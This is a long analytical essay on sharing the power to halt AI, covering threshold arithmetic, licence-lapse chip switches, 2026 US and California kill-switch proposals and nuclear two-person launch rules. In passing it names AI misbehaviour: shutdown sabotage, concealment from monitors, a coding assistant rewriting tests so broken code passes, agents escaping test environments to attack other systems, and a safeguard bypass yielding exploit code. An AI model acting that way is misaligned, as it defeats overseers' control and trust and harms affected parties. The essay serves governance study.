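# Dividing the power to halt AI: multi-key and veto arrangements

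## What it means to divide the power to halt AI

Multi-key and veto arrangements are rules that prevent anyone from taking an important action alone. Armed forces use them for nuclear weapons and companies use them for large payments. Researchers have also proposed them for artificial intelligence. Several governments, agencies or companies would share the power to stop AI, and a set number of them would have to agree before it could be used.

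Halting power here means the practical ability to stop others from developing or using AI, since any company can switch off its own servers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) breaks this power into three capacities. An authority might restrict training, the large computation that produces a model; inference, the running of a finished model; or post-training, the further work that adapts or improves one. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, a ban on training comes too late, and the authority has to govern inference instead. In all three cases, the authority's main leverage is over specialised AI chips, because it can track them, inspect them and perhaps shut them off. Shutting them off is far from assured, and most of the plans for a halt that the paper reviews rely on at least some techniques that were far from ready in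 2025.

### One holder

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit in Berkeley, Barnett and Scher (2025) compare two scenarios for who would hold the power to halt AI. In the one they favour, states jointly build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI on demand. In the other, the United States races ahead and establishes unilateral control over AI development everywhere. They rate the risk of a bad lock-in, such as a stable global authoritarian regime, as high under the American project and as middling, rather than low, even under the shared switch. These ratings are judgements, not measurements.

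Suppose one government alone can halt AI, and that it is careful and honest and stops only projects that really are dangerous. A laboratory in another country would still have to plan around that government's opinion of it. An election or a coup could also give someone else the same power.

Something like this happened on a small scale in June 2026. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government pointed to a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards, so it may well have had a good reason. But it did not publish the order or state its legal basis, and the users abroad who lost access had no say. Anthropic contested the order, arguing that the bypass was narrow and already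 known, that other public models had comparable capability, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a fair and transparent process set out in statute.

Philosopher Philip Pettit's word for the position of those users is *domination*. According to his *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), a person suffers domination in a choice to the extent that another agent can interfere with that choice at its own discretion, with little difficulty or danger to itself, whether or not it ever does. Pettit compares such an agent to a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will. Even when every door is open, people walk through only with the doorkeeper's permission. Domination rests on *arbitrary* power, which its holder can use at will, uncontrolled by the people subject to it. Arbitrary power can still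 be predictable. A slave who learns to predict his master's moods gets whipped less but is still just as much a slave. The point, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, is to make the master less of a master, which improving his character does not do.

Pettit has critics, but his definitions are enough to state the problem. A sole holder of halting power could stop any AI project in the world, and choosing a kinder holder would not remove that power. Republicans' traditional remedy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* (2003), an earlier entry by Pettit, is to divide sovereignty among many bodies so that none has absolute power. Handing out separate keys to an off switch is a literal way of doing that. How much it achieves depends first on some arithmetic.

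### Keys, signatures and thresholds

A key-holder is a person, institution or state whose consent a system requires or counts. The simplest system is a cabinet with two padlocks. Two people each hold the key to one padlock, so neither can open the cabinet alone.

Padlocks quickly become impractical. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), a paper on dividing up cryptographic keys, begins with a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens if and only if at least six of them are present. They need 462 locks, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of the five can open, and there are 462 ways to pick five people out of eleven. Each scientist must carry 252 keys, one for every lock that shuts out five of the other ten.

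Digital signatures do the same job without the ironmongery. A signer has two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. With the private key, which she keeps to herself, she can sign a message. Anyone who has the public key can check that the signature is genuine, and cannot forge one. A machine can therefore store a list of public keys and refuse any instruction that does not carry enough valid signatures from the list. Nothing on the list is secret, so a thief who takes the machine apart learns nothing that would help him sign. A system of this sort is a multisignature scheme. (Secret sharing, which was Shamir's own solution, instead splits one secret into shares so that a set number of shares recovers it.)

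Under a *k-of-n threshold*, at least k of the n key-holders must consent before an act goes ahead. Shamir gives the example of a company that signs its cheques digitally. Giving every executive a copy of the company's key is convenient but makes misuse easy, while requiring all of them to cooperate on each cheque is safe but inconvenient. The usual compromise is to require three signatures, so that a dishonest executive needs two accomplices.

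Every such rule also implicitly sets how many holders it takes to stop the act. If b of the n holders refuse, at most n − b can consent, so the act fails when n − b is smaller than k, or equivalently when b is larger than n − k. The smallest such b is n − k + 1, and any set of holders that large is a *blocking group*.

- Under 2-of-3, the blocking group is 3 − 2 + 1 = 2. One holder can neither act nor obstruct.
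- Under 3-of-5, it is 5 − 3 + 1 = 3. Two holders can refuse, or lose their keys, and the other three can still act.
- Under 3-of-3, it is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Each holder can block the act alone.

When any k of n holders can act, the number needed to act and the number needed to block always add up to n + 1. Raising the threshold by one therefore makes acting harder but reduces the number needed to block by one. Making both harder requires adding more holders. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1 for keeping a key both safe and available, which makes the two numbers equal, as in 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 arrangements. He warned that when everyone must agree, the veto this gives each member can paralyse the group.

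The formula counts keys, but one person can hold several. In another of Shamir's examples, the company president gets three shares, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one. The rule is still "any three shares", so the president can sign alone. A plan with five keys may therefore have fewer than five independent holders.

### Halting by command and halting by lapse

This doesn't settle which act the threshold applies to. For an off switch, it could apply to either of two acts, and raising it would have opposite effects in the two cases.

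Under *halt by command*, AI systems run unless enough key-holders order them to stop, which is how people usually picture a kill switch. Under *halt by lapse*, systems stop unless enough key-holders keep renewing permission to run.

There is a practical case for halt by lapse. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, points out that nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to chips that sit in an unknown place, behind shielding, with no internet connection. His design instead gives each chip an allowance, which starts at zero when the power comes on. A signed licence tops it up, each operation uses some of it, and at zero the chip stops working. An owner who hides the chip from the authorities therefore also prevents it from getting its next licence. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) describe a milder version in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*,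 in which a regulator periodically renews a certificate on the chip, and an expired certificate disables the chip or slows it down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, has proposed a scheme with three signatures that also works by lapse.

Now give the keys to three holders, say agencies in Washington, Beijing and Brussels, and see who can stop the systems under each rule.

| Consents required | Halt by command: who can stop the systems | Halt by lapse: who can stop the systems |
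|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | Any one agency, by ordering it | Only all three, by all refusing to renew |
| 2 of 3 | Any two, by ordering it | Any two, by refusing to renew |
| 3 of 3 | Only all three, by ordering it together | Any one agency, by refusing to renew |

In the bottom row, all three holders must consent. If Brussels comes to believe that current systems are dangerous and the other two disagree, the result depends on the arrangement. Under command, halting requires all three consents, so the systems keep running and Brussels can only argue. Under lapse, running requires all three, so Brussels can stop everything by declining to sign. A high threshold therefore makes halting hard under command and easy under lapse, and the phrase "each party has a veto" is almost uninformative unless it specifies whether the veto is over stopping or over running.

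Sastry and colleagues found the same problem in a related idea, a shared "start switch" that would let chips begin a job only if every party had signed it. They thought this might diffuse power, since no lone actor could launch a risky training run, but might also concentrate enormous power in the hands of each party with a veto. The formula shows why both are right, because a rule requiring unanimous permission has a blocking group of one. In Pettit's terms, a lapse scheme with three mandatory signatures replaces one doorkeeper with three, each of whom can shut the door alone.

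The two methods in the middle row are equivalent while all three agencies can use their keys. When a key is lost, its absence has the same effect as a vote for the default, which is to keep running under command and to halt under lapse. Suppose Beijing's key is lost, or its line is cut, under a 2-of-3 rule. Under command, Washington and Brussels must now both order a halt, so either can prevent one. Under lapse, they must both renew, so either can cause a halt. If two keys are lost, the rules provide no way to halt a command system or to keep a lapse system running.

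Petrie proposes remedies for some of these failures. Because an attacker who destroyed every licensing key would disable the chips permanently, he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. (Where all three signatures are mandatory and the keys have no backups, destroying one key would be enough.) He also suggests licences that last for days, so that if a connection breaks there is time to restore it or carry the licences in by hand. But if the key-holders refuse to renew because they have seen something alarming, chips that already have a licence can keep working until they use up the allowance. Shorter licences would make a deliberate halt faster but accidental halts more common. An accidental halt could be serious: Sastry and colleagues warn that a hostile party or a misaligned AI system could turn a remote disabling mechanism against computing infrastructure, at great financial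 cost and perhaps at some risk to human safety.

### Halting, resuming and changing the rules

There are three powers to divide: the power to halt, the power to resume, and the power to change the rules. A design can divide each of them differently.

Resuming gets much less attention than halting. After the American order of June 2026, access to the two models came back in stages, ending on July 1, once Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass. Somebody decided what evidence was good enough, but hardly any law specifies who should decide or how. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam. Seven contain binding requirements about stopping, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. This gap is a minor problem in a stoppage of under three weeks, but it would be the main problem in the global halt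 that Barnett and Scher have in mind, which might last for decades while researchers learn to build advanced AI safely.

Under a simple lapse scheme, any group that can halt the system can also keep it halted for as long as it likes, because the system runs only while it has k consents. Under command, the designers have to write a separate rule for restarting, and it can require a different number of parties. Suppose any one of the three agencies can order a halt and any two can lift it. Brussels can then stop everything on its own, but Washington and Beijing can restart it within the hour. This gives Brussels a useful way to raise an alarm, but not a veto. If lifting the halt takes all three agencies, Brussels can stop AI indefinitely.

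The power to change the rules covers adding and removing key-holders, replacing lost keys and altering the threshold itself. It is the easiest of the three powers to overlook, and it can undo the other two. If halting takes all three agencies but any two can vote to replace the third, then two are enough to force a halt. When Washington and Beijing want a halt and Brussels does not, they can replace Brussels with a key-holder who agrees with them and then give the order unanimously.

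On a chip, this depends on where the list of public keys is stored. Petrie would build the list into the circuit, which guards against tampering and misconfiguration but also means that nobody can remove a rogue key-holder from the list on chips already made. Sastry and colleagues consider delivering policy changes through updates to the firmware, the low-level software that a manufacturer can revise after sale. That is far more flexible, but if the list is in the firmware, whoever can sign an update can rewrite the list. Even if five governments held the licensing keys and every renewal needed three signatures, a manufacturer with sole control of the firmware could replace all five keys.

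## Shutdown powers held by one authority: the AI kill-switch proposals of 2026

The best-known American proposals of 2026 for an AI kill switch would each give a single authority the power to use it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers want such switches but have left it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when this would be justified. Anyone who wants to divide the power also needs to know whether someone else must agree before the switch is used.

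Under *prior consent*, a halt cannot begin until a second key-holder agrees to it. Under *later review*, one authority starts the halt and somebody else, usually a court, may end it afterwards. If an official orders a shutdown to punish a company for criticising the government, prior consent keeps the company's models running unless the official can persuade or fool the second key-holder. With only later review, the models stop at once and stay off until a court deals with the case. Later review can still offer real protection, but how much depends on how long it takes and whether the reviewer can lift the order.

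### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order against Anthropic in June 2026 is an example of an undivided power in use. According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026), the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

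Three days later, at 5:21 in the afternoon, Anthropic received the directive to bar foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and its own foreign employees. It came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the time and says the letter contained no specific details of the security concern. Formally, the letter imposed a licence requirement on exports of the two models rather than ordering a shutdown. The requirement covered "any destination worldwide" and any foreign person wherever located, according to the wording reproduced in News Times (2026). It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones, Americans also lost access to the two models, though Anthropic's other models kept running.

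Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, Commerce's export-control office, tell a company that it now needs a licence for particular exports.

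It is doubtful that either ground extends this far. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, such as Russia and China, whereas his letter covered nearly everyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident. It is also unclear what Anthropic was exporting. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the company "releases" the technology. Fable's users send prompts and receive answers, but they never see the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The Bureau wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not by itself a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

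Commerce could reply that access amounts to release, because foreign laboratories can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train their own models on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review disputes this, because the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled software, even though a determined engineer can work backwards from it to the source code. The analogy seems fair, though distillation may well be easier than recovering source code.

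The models could be shut off without the agreement of another department, a court, Congress or a foreign government. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). After the shutdown, the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a June 18 letter to Lutnick, raised questions about what appeared to be a significant new use of export controls. On June 23, a company called Legion Legaltech sued the government in federal court in Washington.

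Commerce lifted the controls in two steps. On June 26, after deciding that appropriate safeguards were in place, Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained restricted, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the licence requirement for both models, which ended an 18-day standoff by the count in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 came back the next day.

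By then Anthropic had given the government a lot. The dispute began with a report that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. It still trained a filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more innocent coding requests. Anthropic also promised government evaluators expanded early access to future models, staff to work alongside them, and computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after the company agreed to a set of security commitments. Lutnick said the two sides had been working to ensure Fable's "alignment"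 with US interests (quoted in Fortune by Bove, 2026).

Several of these commitments go far beyond fixing one bypass, and Anthropic was negotiating them while its newest product was switched off. They may all be sensible. Anthropic says that some build on nearly two years of earlier cooperation, and testing dangerous models before release is hard to object to. But an authority that can both start and end a halt alone can demand concessions for ending it, whether or not Commerce did so here. Noqta (2026), a Tunisian outlet, also reports that Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if "circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. If that is right, Anthropic got its models back but is still in the position of Pettit's pedestrian, because Commerce can restrict them again.

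### The AI Kill Switch Act

In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would give the Secretary of Homeland Security statutory power to order a company to slow, suspend or shut down an AI system. The Secretary would act through the director of the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but would not need the agreement of either.

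Before issuing an order, the Secretary must determine that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. Any of four things would count:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- behaviour that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
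- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second has a threshold of harm, and the fourth could cover a great deal. The bill gives alarming examples, such as a system that gains unauthorised access to its own weights, but the list is not exhaustive. Suppose a coding assistant, asked to fix a program, instead rewrites the tests so that the broken program passes. It has arguably pursued an unintended goal, and a Secretary looking for a reason to act could probably find a similar case most weeks. The bill restrains the Secretary by requiring that the action be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Shutting down a major model over doctored tests would presumably fail that requirement, but a court would have to rule on this after the shutdown.

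*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' summary, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". Under the bill's text, however, the power applies only after an incident has happened, and that incident can be far less than catastrophic.

The power would reach systems whose training took more than $100 million of computing at cloud prices, and only where the operator offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary would have to update both definitions by rule every year. So the official who holds the switch would also decide, within limits, whom it can be used on, which is part of the power to change the rules. (The bill does not delegate the definition of a covered incident in the same way.)

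Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu introduced the bill, began inside an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill may not cover this breach, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others. Agents loose on another company's servers are arguably no longer in a test, but coverage would still be in doubt because the model was unreleased. Lieu's copy of the text is dated July 13, over a week before the disclosure, so the drafters probably did not have this case in mind.

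Under the bill, each covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system. Its own staff would stop the system on receiving an order, and the government would have no switch of its own. A company that defied an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. At the maximum rate, a company that only just met the revenue test would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days, while a much larger one might be tempted to pay the fines for a while. The company would have to preserve the weights, which would make the halt reversible. The actions the bill names concern the running of finished systems, and it does not mention stopping a training run.

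The bill sets no limit on how long an order lasts and no test for when the Secretary must lift it. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that time. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule and does not suspend the order in the meantime. Only the company has these rights, so a hospital abroad that relied on the system could not appeal under the bill. Congress would receive a report but would not vote on whether the halt should continue.

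All of this review comes after the halt, so the number of people who must agree beforehand is the same as under the June directive. It is still a clear improvement on the directive, since a company would know which official can act, on what finding, and where to appeal.

The bill had not become law by December 2026. On November 26 it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast, and Lieu wanted it passed before the Congress ends on January 3. His party won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026), and he will chair the House Democratic caucus from January. But the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), thinks the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain because different parties will control Congress and the White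 House.

### California's order and its recommendations

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 that headlines linked to a kill switch. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* explains that the order directed officials and outside experts to develop recommendations by November 16 and did not itself require companies to install a shutoff. It gave nobody the power to halt anything. In 2024 Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required a shutoff. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) attributes his change of mind to growing public alarm after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of testing environments and attacked other companies' systems.

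The recommendations would let state officials order a model stopped if there was compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by the Anadolu Agency. Officials could therefore act before an incident, which the federal bill does not allow. Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, adds that the power would apply when the developer cannot or will not contain the danger. The developer would have the first chance to act but could not veto a shutdown.

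An order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat, and rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed. The federal bill specifies less about how a halt ends. But the state would presumably be the first to judge whether the danger had passed, and no second body would have to consent before the order took effect.

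These were only recommendations. Newsom said in late November that his administration had drafted legislation and that he wanted it passed within 30 days, before he left office. Legislators could propose new bills from December 7, according to CalMatters in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

If both proposals became law, a large AI company in California could face two authorities with shutdown powers. Where both laws applied, either authority could stop the company's models without the other's agreement, which is a 1-of-2 threshold for halting. Dividing the power would require the federal and state authorities to sign the same order, and neither proposal includes that requirement.

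### Presidential opposition and a pause by statute

President Trump has described calls for an AI slowdown as a "conspiracy", CalMatters reported in September. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before companies release new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. But his Commerce Secretary imposed a licence requirement on Fable 5 three days after its release. A president can oppose slowing AI down in general and still have the means to stop a particular model. Blocking a statutory kill switch would leave those means in place, without the findings and appeals that a statute could require.

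The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would have Congress itself pause the development of advanced AI. Legislation is a multi-key arrangement, because the House and the Senate must both pass a bill and the president must sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber override a veto. The Standard reports that the pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had established the required safety rules. A department that was slow to write its rules could therefore prolong the pause without any other institution's consent, though Congress could always pass another law. Both versions of the bill were in committee when The Standard reported on them.

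### Is a single authority worth the risk?

There is a serious case for giving one public authority this power. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, told Hall in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that stopping a system locally is technically trivial, since one can unplug a cable. But a company has little incentive to do it, because a shutdown costs it money and helps its competitors. An outside authority does not have that conflict of interest. It can also act without waiting for a second key-holder who may be asleep, undecided or disputing jurisdiction. That speed matters if AI agents are already attacking other people's computers.

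The need for speed is a better reason to skip a second approval for some halts than for others. The June directive concerned a technique that, according to Anthropic, exposed only what other public models could already do. If the directive had needed a second signature from a judge on call that weekend, Anthropic could have made its case before hundreds of millions of people lost access. If the judge had found the danger real, the halt would have begun perhaps a day later. If a model were already attacking a power grid, a day would be far too long, and the second key-holder would have to be on duty and able to answer within minutes.

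## Two-person rules and launch votes inside one nuclear state

American nuclear missile crews may need a second person's agreement within minutes, at any hour, so the US Air Force keeps two officers on duty together underground. It has also had decades to work out what makes the second person useful, and what happens when that person is asleep, cut off or siding with the first.

### Who counts as a second person

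A two-person rule requires two authorised people to act together. The Air Force's current version is in its *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (U.S. Air Force, 2020), where "surety" covers both the safety and the control of nuclear weapons. It aims to "minimize and detect" opportunities for a lone individual to do something incorrect or unauthorised to a weapon, its launch system or certain critical parts. The version it replaced, *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (U.S. Air Force, 2013), was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" do so. The newer aim is weaker and probably more realistic.

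Each member of a two-person team must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training, and been assigned to the task. Each must also know the task's safety requirements and be able to spot a wrong or unauthorised step promptly. The other requirements would do little good without this ability, because a guard who knows nothing about missile wiring could watch a technician sabotage it and not notice. Team members also have a duty to stop a wrong act.

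In a "no-lone zone", nobody may be alone with a weapon or critical part. When three people are working, one may go to the toilet, provided that this gives no access to the weapon. An opportunity to tamper counts as a violation, even if the person touched nothing. Pettit judges power in much the same way, by what the doorkeeper could do.

The two-person rule guards against an insider acting alone, whether from malice, a breakdown or a mistake. It does much less to stop two insiders who agree with each other. In 1961 a committee of scientists and officials reviewed the Minuteman, a land-based missile the Air Force was about to deploy. The U.S. Air Force's *Fletcher Committee Report* (1961) called the two-person requirement a "rule of thumb" that the Air Force's bomber command used for almost everything, and said nobody knew how likely two people were to collude. Because fifty Minutemen could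 be launched at once, the committee thought adequate safety required more than two people.

The committee also objected to the common practice of multiplying the officers' individual probabilities as if they were independent. In an invented example, each officer has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being willing to join an unauthorised launch. If the two are independent, the chance that both are willing is one in a hundred million. But if, whenever one is willing, the other is willing one time in ten, the chance is one in a hundred thousand, a thousand times higher. The committee doubted that people in similar surroundings are independent, noting that aircraft hijackings and attacks on police officers come in spurts. It also worried about how the job would affect professional officers, for whom "the well done job is doing nothing".

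The committee recommended a screen between the two officers during a launch, and a separate system that would keep every missile disabled until an enabling order arrived over a different network. It also wanted the Air Force to study adding more people to critical tasks, possibly at other locations. Minuteman's launch procedure involves people at more than one location.

### From the order to the launch

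Each launch control centre has two officers and primary responsibility for ten missiles. A squadron has five centres and fifty missiles. *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (University of Arkansas Press, 2016), by a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, describes the equipment of about 1968. By then each centre could monitor all fifty missiles, whereas earlier centres could monitor only their own ten.

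1. An order arrives. Under the current *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (U.S. Air Force, 2023), both officers must authenticate it before they send any command to enable or launch a missile.
2. The officers take out what they need to launch. In the 1968 layout, the launch key sat in a small container that opened only with both officers' combinations.
3. They enable the missiles, using codes that come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command. Major Christopher Picinni, a code controller quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command, compares this step to cocking a pistol.
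4. The two officers turn their controls together, which sends a "launch vote" from their centre to the missiles.
5. A second vote arrives from another control centre or an airborne command post, and the missiles launch.

Descriptions of the keys vary, but in all of them one officer cannot send a vote alone. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles* describes two keys turned in consoles twelve feet apart, too far for one person to reach both. The 1968 description gives the commander a key and the deputy a cooperative switch. For the present system, F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* describes one key and three cooperative switches, all turned at once. The two officers therefore have four controls to turn, and the Albuquerque Journal reported that each operator used both hands when the Air Force demonstrated a launch to reporters in California.

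### A single vote and the power to inhibit

According to the Warren article, "one crew can't launch by themselves." This is true of an immediate launch, but the safety rules imply that one vote is eventually enough if nobody objects in time. Under these rules, a "one-vote timer" must run for at least thirty minutes so that other centres can notice a lone launch command and inhibit it. This delay would have little point if a lone vote could never launch anything.

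Such an arrangement has an obvious military purpose, though the safety rules don't mention it. If every launch needed two votes, an enemy could disable fifty missiles by destroying four control centres and any aircraft able to vote. A timer would let a surviving crew carry out its orders. The drawback is that the missile cannot distinguish a centre that has lost its communications from one that has no objection.

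In peacetime, the safety rules deal with this by making missiles harder to launch when a check is missing. At least two centres must normally be able to monitor and inhibit each missile. If one centre could launch a missile and no other could inhibit it, personnel must make the missile safe by hand. If only one centre in the squadron is working, its launch panel may normally carry only the inhibit code, and both officers must stay awake. At higher states of alert, the Air Force can put the launch codes back, but two crews (four officers) must then be on duty in the centre, and both crews must authenticate the order.

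Crews that see signs of an unauthorised launch command must begin inhibiting it at once. This power gives them a limited veto. The Warren article explains that several centres can override a single centre that tries to inhibit an authorised launch.

| Action | Who must agree | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending one centre's vote | Both officers in the centre | Either officer, by refusing |
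| Launching immediately | Two centres, or one centre and an airborne command post | Anyone whose vote is needed to reach two |
| Launching on a lone vote after the delay | One centre, if no other centre inhibits | Another centre, by inhibiting in time |
| Launching over an inhibit command | Several centres together | No single centre |

The first two rows are thresholds to act, and the third contains a real veto. Setting aside the timer and the aircraft, a launch takes votes from two of the five centres, so the blocking group is 5 − 2 + 1 = 4. One rogue crew therefore can't launch immediately, but one crew that refuses a presidential order can't prevent a launch either. The Air Force wanted protection against crews that launch without orders, but it also needed the missiles to launch if a few crews were dead or unwilling.

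These safeguards depend on people following the rules and on the cables working. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports that the Air Force punished two crews in 2013 for leaving the blast door open while one officer slept. One officer may sleep on duty, but only with the door secured. Cronk (2010), in *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say*, reports that a fault in October 2010 cut communication between a control centre in Wyoming and fifty missiles for nearly 45 minutes. An Air Force spokesman said the public was never in danger, and losing contact is far less serious than an unauthorised launch. But the outage lasted longer than the minimum delay in today's rules, and the centre could not have inhibited a launch while it was out of contact.

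### The president's order

The president alone decides whether the United States should use nuclear weapons, and none of these people has a say. The president may seek advice but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, does not need the agreement of Congress or the military. Neither can overrule the order. The president identifies himself to the Pentagon with codes from a card he carries, and the military authenticates the order and passes it on. In 2021 General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

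Officers are still supposed to obey only lawful orders. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, has written that they must follow orders that are legal and come from competent authority. An order to destroy a city for no military reason would presumably fail that test. But the Congressional Research Service thinks that doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A general in the conference can raise such doubts with the president, while two junior officers with a coded message and a checklist have much less information for judging whether the order is lawful.

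In 1973, Air Force Major Harold Hering, who was training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know this. It removed Hering from training and eventually discharged him. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum tells the story in *How the End Begins* (2011).

Hering's question was a good one, because the authentication codes only establish who sent the order, and they work equally well whether the president is calm, drunk or delusional. But the Air Force understandably didn't want to let crews decide. Every pair of officers would then have a veto over national policy, which they would exercise with very little information, and an enemy might doubt that the missiles would ever be launched. Hering had found a missing check, but launch crews were probably the wrong people to provide it.

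### Speed, civilian control and reform

The usual defence of sole authority starts with how little time the president would have to respond to an attack. Missiles from Russia could arrive in around thirty minutes, and missiles from submarines near the coast in perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president might have less than ten minutes to decide after officers have detected the attack and assembled the conference. General Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, has said that the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision. Even critics mostly accept that nobody could consult Congress in that time.

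But this argument applies only to a response to an attack. If the president is considering using nuclear weapons first, there may be days to consult, and the United States has never ruled out first use. Some analysts would go further and remove the option of launching quickly under attack, because American warning systems gave several false alarms during the Cold War. Defenders of that option reply that the president can always choose to wait, and that having both options strengthens deterrence.

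The other defence of sole authority is that it keeps nuclear weapons under civilian control. In August 1945, after the second atomic bombing, President Truman ordered that nobody use another bomb without his approval (The Republic of Agora, 2025). This took the decision away from the military, and few people would want to give it back. But Truman's order only made the president's consent necessary, while sole authority also makes it sufficient. Congress and the attorney general's office are civilian bodies too, so giving either of them a vote would not give the military any more power.

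The main proposals do something of this kind for first use. The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Ted Lieu and Senator Edward Markey reintroduced in 2025, would bar a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested in 2017 that the defence secretary should certify that such an order is genuine and the attorney general that it is lawful. This would be quicker than a vote in Congress but weaker, since the president can dismiss both officials and look for replacements who will sign. Other bills listed by the Congressional Research Service would adopt a policy of no first use, or require the defence secretary to notify Congress before any nuclear strike ordered without a declaration of war. Such notice would be useful, but it would not let Congress block the strike. The Council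 on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* describes limits on a first strike as possible and changes to retaliation policy as unlikely.

Lieu also sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, under which a single secretary could act before a court reviewed the decision. The two positions are compatible because the case for prior consent gets stronger as mistakes become harder to repair. A company can turn a wrongly halted model back on, perhaps after heavy losses, but a nuclear strike can't be reversed.

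### The submarine B-59

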